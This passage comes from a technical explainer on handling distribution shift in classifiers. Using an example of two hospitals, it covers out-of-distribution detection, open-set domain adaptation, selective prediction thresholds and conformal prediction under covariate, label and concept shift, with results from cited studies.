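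The theorem is also limited to features on the training distribution, so it doesn't determine what the encoder does with inputs that never occur there. A network trained only on X-rays could still produce strange features for a photograph of a street, and only experiments can show how often it does.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 11 collections that each cover one kind of image, such as colon tissue, satellite pictures or butterflies. They left a third of the classes out of training to serve as new classes from the same domain, and repeated this five times with different classes. For other domains, they used unrelated images such as digits, street numbers and textures. The table averages results over ten of the collections, excluding one of rocks. It compares a fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, with frozen features from DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels on varied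 images.

| Score | False positives, new classes | AUROC, new classes | False positives, other domains | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, fine-tuned | 61.8% | 0.783 | 38.9% | 0.874 |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 0.761 | 25.8% | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned | 59.9% | 0.784 | 16.2% | 0.944 |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.651 | 0.9% | 0.996 |
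| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 0.758 | 2.5% | 0.992 |

The false-positive rates are for a 95% true-positive rate. Yang and colleagues do not say which group counts as positive, but it is probably the unfamiliar images, because elsewhere they count rejected familiar images as false positives. If so, using the fine-tuned network's top probability to catch 95% of images from other domains would also flag 38.9% of familiar images. With the frozen features, catching 95% of images from other domains would flag only 0.9% of familiar images, but catching 95% of images from new classes would flag 79.7%.

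The fine-tuned network had not lost all information about the domain. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the network's features, separated other domains much better than the network's top probability did, so part of the problem was the choice of score. Results also varied widely between outside datasets. For the network trained on colon tissue, the top probability's false-positive rate was 96% for textures but only 3% for chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure domain information directly, and that a detector may fail to use information the features contain.

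The paper studies training on one domain, so applying its result to alignment is an inference. Ordinary training does not reward keeping domain features, whereas alignment penalises those that separate A from B. Alignment therefore plausibly removes more of the features needed to detect third domains that differ in similar ways. However, an aligned encoder also trains on two domains, which the theorem does not cover.

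### The two-stage filter

Yang and colleagues' remedy uses separate features for the two tasks.

1. Compute the image's features with the frozen DINOv2 model and measure its distance to its nearest neighbours among the training images, using 50 neighbours. Reject the image if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile for the training images.
2. Give the remaining images to the fine-tuned network, and use an ordinary detector on its features to look for new classes.

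The first stage should reject a chest X-ray sent by mistake to a colon tissue classifier. An unfamiliar tumour should pass that stage because it is still colon tissue, so the second stage has to detect it. The argument against averaging the two scores is that each detector would dilute the other's score on the task the other does well.

The filter nearly eliminated the problem with other domains but hardly changed the detection of new classes. By design, it also rejects about 1% of ordinary images. A few odd training images can make it much too permissive. For example, the rock collection included what appears to be a marble countertop, and its distance threshold was nearly four times the colon collection's. With that threshold, the false-positive rate for other domains was 52.5%. Lowering the percentile from 99 to 98 cut the rate to 27.9%.

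In the hospital example, the first-stage filter would work outside the aligned features, so alignment couldn't disable it. The engineers would need to include B's scans among the reference images, or the filter might reject many of them. Including them would also widen the accepted region, which may let in some scans from C.

### New classes and noisy images

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a related conflict in the opposite direction, where training a model to be unsure about new classes can make it worse at classifying noisy images of familiar ones. Many detectors train on extra images from outside the known classes, called auxiliary outliers, and learn to give every class the same probability on them. The model may then become unsure about noisy images too, because they can look similar to the outliers.

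Their theorem gives a lower limit on the log loss for noisy images:

loss on noisy images ≥ C − √(2 × (detection loss − log K)) − 2d

The detection loss is lowest when the model is completely unsure about new classes, where it equals log K for K classes. The term d measures how much the disagreement between two models can differ between noisy images and new classes, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the family of models. Lowering the detection loss from 0.5 to 0.02 above its minimum raises the limit by 0.8.

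The result depends on d being small. If noisy images and new classes are very different, the bound may be too low to matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that d should be limited because new classes can be almost anything, so some will resemble the familiar ones. Their argument is reasonable for tuberculosis and pneumonia, but less so for X-rays and street scenes. The bound also applies to log loss, which can rise even when the model's answers stay the same, so it can't show how much accuracy a model will lose.

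In their experiments, accuracy sometimes fell sharply. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the share of new-class images that the model accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images | New-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, top probability | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
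| Training for high entropy on outliers | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| POEM | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| SCONE, designed to balance both goals | 96.0% | 78.8% | 7.0% |
| DPN, a Bayesian method | 95.7% | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Accuracy on clean images barely changed, so checking only that would not reveal the damage. In a separate test, increasing the weight on high entropy steadily improved detection but raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.6% without the penalty to 18.5% at the highest weight. The conflict is weaker in some cases. DPN lost less than two points in the table. On a larger collection with 200 classes, training for high entropy lowered accuracy on noisy images by only 0.1 points, although it also improved detection less.

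Zhang and colleagues reply that the conflict disappears if the model separates two kinds of uncertainty. Their network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. With two classes, this distribution might be concentrated near a pneumonia probability of 0.8, or spread over a wide range of probabilities that average 0.8. The prediction and its entropy are the same in both cases, but the second has more *distributional uncertainty*, which should indicate an unfamiliar input. Their method raises distributional uncertainty on the auxiliary outliers while keeping the averaged prediction close to its earlier value.

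This worked well in their tests, where it was the only method to combine strong detection with no loss of accuracy on noisy images. However, users can no longer rely on entropy as the warning and must check the distributional score instead. The method also needs auxiliary outliers, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The hospitals would have to find scans that show neither healthy lungs nor pneumonia, and hope that what the model learns from them applies to tuberculosis.

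None of these models had undergone domain alignment, but Zhang and colleagues note that domain adaptation also encourages invariant predictions, which seem to conflict with detection. Replacing the noisy images in their bound with B's scans suggests why. If C is large enough for the bound to matter, a model with a low loss on B's scans can't also be completely unsure about diseases that resemble them.

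### How alignment can absorb an unknown disease

An aligned model is most likely to miss an unknown class when the target data used for alignment already contains it. Suppose A's scans are half healthy and half pneumonia, while B's are 40% healthy, 40% pneumonia and 20% tuberculosis. If the features at B have the same distribution as at A, the tuberculosis scans must have features that also occur among A's healthy and pneumonia scans. A threshold set to flag 5% of scans would then flag at most a quarter of the tuberculosis scans.

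Chen, Lou and colleagues, in *Evidential Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2022), warn that aligning whole domains may shrink the gap between known and unknown classes. Fang, Easwaran and colleagues, in *Your Data Is Not Perfect* (2024), add that the model may struggle to distinguish a change in domain from a change in meaning. For example, a dark scan could show pneumonia, which the model knows, imaged on a new scanner, or it could show a new disease.

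*Open-set adaptation* allows the target to contain classes absent from the source. *Universal adaptation* also allows the source to contain classes absent from the target, and doesn't require engineers to know which classes the domains share. In both, the model should classify target inputs from the shared classes and label all others "unknown".

### Separating unknown classes before aligning

The usual solution is to align only the target inputs that seem to belong to known classes. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential early method, Separate to Adapt, which first measures how similar each target input is to each source class. It treats the most similar inputs as examples of known classes and the least similar as examples of unknown ones, then trains a classifier on them to sort the rest. The paper's own method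 also gradually selects target inputs with confident predictions, and it aligns features and predicted labels together.

The model needs good features to find the unknown classes, but it has to exclude those classes to learn good features. Li and colleagues cite an observation that many unknown inputs can enter the alignment early in training, when the model can't yet separate them, and that later training may not undo the damage. High confidence also doesn't reliably identify known inputs, particularly when the adapted model is overconfident.

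Researchers disagree about whether to separate known from unknown classes and align the domains in one stage or two. *In defense of the two-stage framework for open-set domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (2026) argues that a one-stage method for labelling pixels harmed performance on known classes and learned too little about unknown ones. *SoDa2* (2026) uses a single stage but trains two encoders on images that record many wavelengths of light. One encoder aligns its features across domains with MMD. The other trains only on target data, so alignment can't suppress the target's distinctive features. The method then compares the two sets of features, which tend to be more alike for unknown classes than for known ones.

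Other methods change the score or the kind of alignment. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) describes one method that uses rotated images to identify new classes and another that aligns the shared classes while keeping the target's own classes separate. Fang and colleagues match target images to a prototype for each source class and give each image its own threshold for "unknown".

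Chen and colleagues align only inputs from the two domains that are among each other's nearest neighbours, and use an evidential score to find unknown classes. In their three-class example, output values of (12, 12, 12) and (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) both give a top probability of 0.33, but the evidential uncertainty, which is the number of classes divided by the sum of the values, is 0.08 for the first and 0.91 for the second. The first input is ambiguous but familiar, while the second has little evidence for any class. Their method sets a separate threshold for each class, two standard deviations below the average log evidence for that class in the source. This needs no target labels, but it could reject familiar target inputs if a change of scanner lowers their evidence.

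### Results and what they require

The standard measure is the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and accuracy on unknown ones. It is low if either accuracy is low. A model that is right on 90% of known inputs but detects only 10% of unknown ones has an H-score of 18%.

Methods had improved by 2022. On a transfer from simulated to real images, Chen and colleagues reached 55.3%, compared with 30.5% for UAN, an early universal method. On a collection of office objects, they reached 85.4%, compared with 63.5% for UAN. More recent results still depend heavily on the task. *Towards Unsupervised Open-Set Graph Domain Adaptation via Dual Reprogramming* (2025) reports H-scores of 66.3% and 64.4% on two transfers between networks of academic papers. Li and colleagues compared their method with 24 others on six image datasets and report that it performed best.

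These scores may overstate what engineers can achieve without target labels. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (2026) chose among 20 settings per method by their H-scores on separate validation transfers. This keeps the choice independent of the final test but, as the paper notes, requires labelled target data. Repeated domain shifts can also reduce performance. *GMM-COMET* (2026) attributes one decline to class prototypes, especially those for unknown classes, that went out of date after each shift. Its own method performed more consistently.

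No method can work for every combination of shift and new class. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves that for any algorithm, there are cases where a perfect classifier exists but the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%. This holds even if each known class has some inputs that belong to no other class, known or new.

They also give two conditions that make detection possible with enough data. Some classifier in the chosen family must separate the new class perfectly from the known ones, and every known-class input at B must be of a kind that also occurs at A. The engineers could then look for a classifier that flags as many of B's scans as possible while flagging none of A's. It would not flag known diseases at B, because similar scans exist at A, so it would flag only the new disease. Chaudhari and colleagues' method,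 CoLOR, develops this kind of constrained rule for large networks. It did significantly better than existing methods on images and text, and still worked when the new class was a small part of the target.

If B's scanner makes every image darker than any at A, the second condition fails and the classifier could flag all of B. Alignment is meant to fix this by making the known classes overlap, but B's scans are unlabelled, so they can't be used to tell which dark scans belong to known classes. Detection is therefore hardest to guarantee when people most want alignment.

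### Better detection on plant photographs

One recent experiment found that simple alignment can improve the detection of unknown classes. Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on PlantVillage, which has photographs of single leaves against plain backgrounds. The target domain was PlantDoc, which has leaves cropped from field and internet photographs. The two collections share 21 classes. The unknown inputs were 490 PlantDoc crops from seven classes that PlantVillage lacks.

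The network correctly classified 99.7% of new PlantVillage images but only 32% of PlantDoc images, where its confidence still averaged 80%. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, it rejected 46% of unknown-class images and 38% of known-class ones, so rejection was only a weak sign that the class was new.

Xiang and colleagues set aside 199 known-class PlantDoc crops and tested on the other 1,882, along with the unknown classes. They repeated this ten times with different crops set aside. The adaptation methods used these crops without labels, and the labels served only to set the temperature and thresholds afterwards. They compared three methods:

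- **Adaptive batch normalisation** replaced the averages and variances inside the network's normalisation layers with values from the target crops.
- **Moment matching** shifted and rescaled each source feature to give it the target's mean and variance, then trained a new linear classifier on the transformed source features.
- **Domain-adversarial training** trained a small network and a domain discriminator on top of fixed ResNet features.

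Selective risk is the error rate on the images the model answers. The threshold was set with the target of having the model answer 80% of known-class images. The AUROC measures how well each method's best score separates unknown classes from known ones.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for unknown classes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, top probability | 32.1% | 0.583 | 64.3% |
| No adaptation, entropy | 32.1% | 0.610 | 64.6% |
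| Adaptive batch normalisation | 34.3% | 0.611 | 62.3% |
| Moment matching | 36.6% | 0.648 | 59.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 25.2% | 0.577 | 71.7% |
| Frozen DINOv2, no adaptation | 43.2% | 0.764 | 52.0% |

Moment matching improved all three measures, which suggests that alignment does not always harm detection. But this form of alignment avoids the main dangers. It transforms the source features and leaves the encoder unchanged, so it discards no information about target images. It also matches only the mean and variance of each feature. Finally, the crops used for adaptation contained no unknown classes, so alignment could not match unknown leaves to the known diseases.

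Domain-adversarial training can discard information, and it did worse on every measure in the table. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it disrupted features needed for classification. It may also have had too little data, with only 199 target crops. Its accuracy varied a lot between repeats. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adversarial alignment harms detection in general.

The choice of features mattered more than any adaptation method. A linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 0.764 without any alignment. Fine-tuning seems to have made detection worse. With an energy score, which measures the overall size of the raw outputs, a frozen ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.676 and the fine-tuned one had 0.607. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' argument that training on a narrow domain discards useful information, although here all the test images came from the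 field and only the classes were new.

Ensembles did not reliably detect unknown classes either. Five networks that started from the same fine-tuned ResNet disagreed slightly less about unknown classes than about known ones. After calibration, their disagreement had an AUROC of 0.397, worse than guessing. Five linear classifiers on the frozen DINOv2 features disagreed about twice as much on unknown classes, and their calibrated entropy had an AUROC of 0.779, the best in the study. That ensemble was still wrong on 51.7% of the images it answered at the 80% setting.

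## How should predictions be used when some shift may remain?

Engineers can use uncertainty to choose which predictions people should check first. To find out how often the unchecked predictions are wrong, they need some labels from the target domain.

### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose the aligned classifier labels 1,000 scans at hospital B. It is uncertain about 200 of them and wrong on 80 of those. It is confident about the other 800 and wrong on 64 of those.

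High uncertainty is a good reason to check a scan here, because the model is wrong on 40% of the uncertain scans and only 8% of the confident ones. Most uncertain predictions are still right, so high uncertainty doesn't prove an error. Low uncertainty doesn't show that a scan is familiar or that the prediction is right, and 64 of the 144 errors (44%) are among the confident predictions.

| Prediction | What could produce it at B | Consequence |
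|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and right | Clear pneumonia on a darker image whose features fall near the boundary between the classes | A radiologist spends time on a correct answer |
| Uncertain and wrong | A faint shadow that fits both diagnoses | A radiologist can correct the error |
| Confident and right | A typical case on a darker image, where the encoder ignores brightness | The model saves time |
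| Confident and wrong | Tuberculosis that looks like pneumonia, or features that go with a different diagnosis at A | Nobody checks the scan |

The score can't distinguish between the two kinds of confident prediction. Penso warns that in medical imaging, a confident mistake can have disastrous consequences if no human reviews it.

### Keep a shift detector outside the aligned features

Alignment can hide a shift from any score that uses the aligned features, so the engineers need a detector that doesn't use them. It could measure how far each scan lies from its nearest neighbours in the feature space of a separate pretrained network, as in the two-stage filter for unfamiliar images.

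Since B's scans already differ from A's, the engineers should compare new scans with B's scans from when they last checked the model against labels. An alarm then means that something at B has changed since that check.

The detector is less useful for deciding which predictions are wrong. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news article. When they included distance from familiar data in a score that predicts errors, the score learned from two example shifts that predictions on unfamiliar inputs are usually wrong. This was true of only some other shifts. Using distance only to choose which threshold to apply to an input made little difference.

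Some evidence suggests that encoders whose features change little under a shift make more confident errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs with artificial clouds, noise and blur. Features changed less in encoders pretrained on such photographs than in those pretrained on ordinary pictures. Confident errors on images whose features had moved more than usual made up 14% of the first group's predictions and 6% of the second's. This is only a correlation, and one encoder with stable features was the least overconfident. But alignment trains an encoder to ignore differences between domains, so the finding is another reason to keep a detector outside the aligned encoder.

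A detector can also count predicted labels. If the model used to answer "pneumonia" for 5 of every 50 scans and now does so for 15 of 50, the chi-squared statistic is 22.2, far above the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, a test of this kind detected 95–99% of the changes in class frequencies that detectors based on confidence or features had missed. The test would miss such changes in a perfectly aligned model, because that model must give each answer at the same rate at both hospitals. The engineers should therefore count the predictions of an unaligned model.

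### Compare scores at B with held-out scores from A

The next step is to compare the aligned model's uncertainty on new scans from both hospitals, looking for unusually low scores as well as high ones. If the scores differ between hospitals, the engineers can check whether a change in class frequencies explains the difference.

Even if the scores match, the engineers still need labels, because a model's confidence may hardly change when evidence is missing. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), researchers gave a Gemini model a third as many frames from each video, and its confidence changed only modestly.

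### Label a random sample that includes confident predictions

Hospital B's radiologists will label the scans they review, so if they review only uncertain scans, the engineers learn nothing about the confident errors. The labels can also mislead the engineers. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that when outcomes are visible only for selected cases, the relation between input and label can appear to have changed when it hasn't. For example, if doctors order a laboratory test only when a faint shadow comes with a fever, the tested patients will have pneumonia more often than patients with that shadow do overall.

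The remedy is to draw scans at random and have radiologists label all of them without seeing the model's answers, so that the answers don't influence the labels.

Suppose the engineers label 100 randomly chosen confident predictions and find 8 errors. The 95% interval for the error rate among all confident predictions is about 4% to 15%. If B makes 40,000 confident predictions a year, that range is 1,600 to 6,000 errors. A hospital that tolerates an error rate of up to 10% can't tell from this sample whether the model is good enough. With 80 errors in 1,000 labels, the interval would narrow to about 6.5% to 10%.

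A small sample gives even less information about subgroups. If only five of the 100 patients are children and the model is right about all five, its error rate for children could still be as high as 52%. A hospital that is worried about errors on children should label a separate random sample of them.

### Set the threshold on those labels

*Selective prediction* means that the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. In the example of 1,000 scans, the model's coverage (the share of scans it answers) is 80%, and its selective risk (the error rate on the scans it answers) is 8%.

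*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares how such a model ranks its predictions with a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct prediction before any wrong one. The model is right on 856 of the 1,000 scans, so with a perfect ranking it could answer 800 without an error. The whole 8% therefore comes from the order in which the score ranks the scans, and recalibration that keeps this order can't reduce it.

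It is tempting to try many thresholds on the labelled sample and keep the one with the lowest error rate. But a threshold can look good by luck, and trying more of them makes this more likely. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses a standard correction:

1. Fix the list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted examples and the errors among them, and compute an upper limit on the true error rate.
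3. Make each limit stricter to allow for the number tested. With 315 candidate rules and a 5% chance of any failure overall, each limit may fail with a chance of only 0.016%.
4. Among the thresholds whose limit is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most examples.

This correction requires many labels. A single threshold chosen in advance must accept at least 59 labelled examples without an error to certify an error rate below 5%. If the threshold is chosen from 315 candidates, it must accept at least 171. Gogulapati's classifier of small photographs was 92.9% accurate. With 1,000 labels, an entropy threshold met the 5% target, and the model gave predictions for 85% of test images, of which 2.1% were wrong. With 250 labels, no threshold on a score based on feature distance could meet the target. All these images came from the same distribution as the training data.

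Saeed and colleagues test thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first that fails. Each test can use the full allowed chance of failure, rather than a share of it, because they test a looser threshold only if all the stricter ones have passed.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how many target labels a threshold might need. In one test, a language model was moved from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, and the threshold was set using labels from the new set alone. The model answered no questions with fewer than 50 labels, 27.7% with 50, and 70.4% with 500. On a transfer between two sets of open questions, it answered none with any number of labels tested.

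### Does selective prediction survive a shift?

Thresholds set on source data sometimes work on new data but often fail. Rabanser and Papernot found that, on simulated data and corrupted photographs, models fell further below the perfect ranking as shifts became stronger. They also found a gap on tissue images from a new hospital. They recommend combining abstention with shift detection or a more robust ranking.

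In *Beyond Accuracy*, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions lost nearly all its benefit as the shifts grew, and it reduced accuracy for the most overconfident encoders. Between clean images and those with moderate artificial cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and a measure of how far the confidence ranking falls short of a perfect one rose from 0.038 to 0.187.

The choice of uncertainty score can also matter. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trained tumour classifiers on tissue images from three centres with the same make of scanner, then tested them on images from other clinics and scanners. With one method's uncertainty score, accuracy on the remaining images fell as the model rejected more of them. The paper's own method gave the best ranking of images by uncertainty.

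Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 10%. They set the thresholds using labels from familiar data and two example shifts, then tested them on new shifts. With a learned uncertainty score, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. It did so in 5 to 15 tests with the top probability, and in 9 to 14 with conformal prediction sets, which have a different guarantee. Including example shifts when setting the thresholds may have helped, but the method offers no guarantee for new shifts.

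*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It set thresholds on one benchmark of long factual answers and applied them to another, and the error rates stayed broadly near their targets, especially when the targets were low. Hospital B can't know in advance which of these results its model will resemble, so it needs to check the threshold against its own labels.

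None of these models had undergone domain alignment. Even the best adapted plant-disease classifier misclassified 59% of the images for which it gave a prediction, so a threshold that keeps coverage high can leave an unacceptable error rate.

### Refer uncertain cases and repeat the checks

When the model abstains, someone or something else has to provide the answer. A radiologist is the obvious choice, but a shift can greatly increase the radiologist's workload. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to separate benign from malignant nodules and applied them unchanged to a second collection of images. The AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and the ECE rose from 1.4% to 19.0%.

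With the thresholds unchanged, 83.7% of the new images went to radiologists. Shift explains only part of this, since the engineers had set the first threshold to let through only half of the original images. But the result shows that a cautious rule can leave few images for the model to handle. Sadib and colleagues call for each site to recalibrate the model and validate the thresholds before clinical use.

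Another model can serve as a cheaper fallback if it makes different mistakes from the first. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding that two kinds of language-model judge tend to make mistakes on the same items, so passing cases from one to the other is less useful. At B, a second predictor that uses the same aligned features would probably also tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

The engineers need to repeat the checks as B changes. After an alarm, they can switch to a stricter threshold until new labels arrive, as Saeed and colleagues do. But a change in diagnostic rules may not trigger an alarm, so the hospital should also label random samples on a fixed schedule. With 100 confident predictions per sample, the engineers would probably notice a rise in the error rate from 8% to 20%, but probably not a rise to 12%.

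If the engineers realign the model, they also have to set a new threshold, because the scores will have changed. They should also check that the update helps. Saeed and colleagues accept an update only if it improves accuracy on new labelled examples and lowers accuracy on earlier data by no more than 5 points. However, for their larger model, this rule left accuracy 0.4 to 1.4 points below that of simpler methods.

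### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method. Suppose the engineers have 99 labelled scans from B that the model didn't train on, and want the sets to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

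1. Give each labelled scan a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.7.
3. For a new scan, include every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.7, meaning that its probability is at least 0.3.

A scan with a pneumonia probability of 0.95 gets the set {pneumonia}. One with a probability of 0.6 gets {pneumonia, healthy}, which the hospital can treat as an abstention. The guarantee holds because, when the new scan's score is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the labelled scans and the new one to come from the same distribution, but it doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated.

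The guarantee is an average over all scans, so the single-label answers can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 300 of 1,000 scans get both labels and 700 get one. A set with both labels always contains the right diagnosis, so if 100 sets leave it out, all 100 are single-label answers, and 14% of those 700 answers are wrong.

Coverage can also be low for the patients the model handles worst. Zhou and colleagues took a tumour classifier trained at one hospital and tested it on a mixture of 90% images from that hospital and 10% from another. They used between 200 and 2,000 labelled images from the mixture. Standard conformal sets reached 90% coverage overall, but coverage was well below 90% on images where the classifier was unreliable. They then used some of the labels to train a second model that predicts when the classifier is wrong. This improved coverage on the unreliable images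 without making the sets much larger on average.

Engineers can use conformal prediction with alignment if they set aside some labelled target cases to calibrate it. *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (Ahmed, 2026) combines adversarial alignment with conformal prediction calibrated on labels from separate target patients, and treats a prediction set containing both "attack" and "no attack" as an abstention. The patients were partly simulated, so the study doesn't show how well this would work in a clinic.

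### Conformal prediction under covariate and label shift

If the engineers use labelled scans from A instead of B, they need to correct for the shift. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage failed when the images changed, and warned that it also fails when the class frequencies change. The paper recommends new calibration data for each domain.

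Suppose 10% of A's patients and 50% of B's are children, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of adults and 45% of children. Coverage is 90% at A but 70% at B. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects this with importance weights, which are again 5 for each child's scan and 0.56 for each adult's. The children's higher scores then count for more, so the threshold rises and the sets get larger.

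Weighting the labelled sample reduces its effective size and makes coverage more variable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains. A standard formula for the effective size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 scans from A with the weights above, this gives 360, so the sample is about as informative as 360 unweighted scans.

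This works only under covariate shift, and only if every kind of scan at B also occurs at A (*KMM-CP*, 2026). The weights must also come from unaligned features.

For label shift, each scan's weight depends on its diagnosis. If pneumonia makes up 10% of cases at A and 50% at B, a labelled pneumonia scan from A gets a weight of 5. The engineers can estimate B's class frequencies from unlabelled scans, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) does, but only if each class looks the same at both hospitals.

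They can also avoid estimating the frequencies by setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this approach, called Mondrian conformal prediction. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for at least 90% of pneumonia patients and at least 90% of healthy ones, overall coverage is at least 90% whatever the proportion of each. This too requires each class to look the same at both hospitals.

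Neither correction works for an unknown concept shift. In the earlier example, a mark usually goes with pneumonia at A and with healthy lungs at B. A model calibrated at A gives every scan's favoured diagnosis a probability of 0.9. With a target of 80%, each set contains only that diagnosis, so coverage is 90% at A and 10% at B. Scans and diagnoses each have the same distribution at both hospitals, so the weights for covariate shift and for label shift are all 1. The engineers need labels from B to discover the problem. If they use those labels to set the threshold, the basic guarantee holds again without any assumption about how B differs from A.

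Some methods use the model's own predicted labels instead. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) proved lower bounds on target coverage for this approach, but the bounds depend on how far the inputs within each class have moved. In tests on digits and small photographs, their method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

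### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Labels are expensive, so many researchers have tried to estimate a model's target accuracy without them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence* in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Penso and Goldberger's calibration method can use this technique. Suppose the model is right on 90% of A's held-out scans. The threshold is then the confidence level that 90% of those scans exceed. If 75% of B's scans exceed it, the estimated accuracy at B is 75%.

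The method worked better than earlier ones. Its estimates were usually within 6 points of the true accuracy for corrupted photographs, digits, satellite pictures and product reviews, but they were off by about 7 to 20 points when the test images showed new kinds of object within each known class. A hospital that starts treating a new group of patients could face a similar problem.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate target accuracy for every shift. The accuracy depends on how labels relate to inputs in the target, which engineers can infer from unlabelled data only if they assume something about the shift. Two common assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates for the same scans.

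For example, suppose half of A's patients have pneumonia, and scans show a shadow in 90% of those with pneumonia and 30% of healthy patients. The model predicts pneumonia whenever a scan shows a shadow, so it predicts pneumonia for 60% of A's scans and has an error rate of 20%. At B, 84% of scans show a shadow.

- **Under label shift**, pneumonia has become more common. A share of 90% explains the shadows, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 12%.
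- **Under covariate shift**, a shadow means pneumonia in 75% of cases, as at A, and a clear scan means pneumonia in 12.5%. The error rate is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 23%.

B's unlabelled scans fit both explanations equally well. A method that gives the right answer under one must be wrong under the other.

Newer methods improve the estimates but still need assumptions. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) reweight the rows of a source table until the distribution of each column and of the model's predictions roughly matches the target's, while keeping the weights as even as possible. They use the weighted error rate as their estimate, and report estimates 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. The method assumes that a single model could do well in both domains, which corresponds to a small best joint error in the Ben-David bound. Amoukou and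 colleagues acknowledge that if the domains are incompatible, no reweighting method can give a reliable estimate.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a general pretrained model to check the original model's predictions. Its method, FRAP, first adjusts the pretrained model's predictions so that their distribution is close to the original model's, which makes the two easier to compare. The paper warns that agreement between models can increase even when they are consistently wrong. A pretrained model's predictions could reveal a change that alignment has hidden, but they can't show that B's radiologists use different diagnostic rules.

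According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where the change comes from, but changes in population and data quality can occur together. The hospitals could use an estimate from these methods to decide how urgently they need labels. An estimated fall from 90% to 75%, for example, would justify labelling a sample at once. They would still need labels if the estimate showed no change.

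### What each kind of shift requires

| Shift from A to B | What uncertainty can show | Which correction applies | What still needs labels from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with every kind of scan also present at A | Scans that have moved towards the boundary between classes | Weight A's labelled scans by how common they are at B, using unaligned features | Whether the same scan means the same diagnosis |
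| Covariate shift, with scans unlike any at A | Possibly nothing, since confidence may rise | None from A's labels alone; detect these scans with unaligned features and refer them | Accuracy on the new kinds of scan |
| Label shift | A change in average uncertainty, but not which scans are wrong | Estimate B's class frequencies and adjust the probabilities, or set a conformal threshold for each class | Whether each class looks the same at both hospitals |
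| Conditional shift, such as darker images | Some of the errors, unless alignment has hidden the change | Align within each class, then set thresholds on B's labels | Whether the aligned features go with the same diagnoses |
| Concept shift with the same scans | Nothing | Retrain the predictor or reset the thresholds with B's labels | Both finding the shift and correcting it |
| New class | Cases that fit no known class well | Use a separate detector for new classes and refer what it flags | How many cases of the new class get confident answers |
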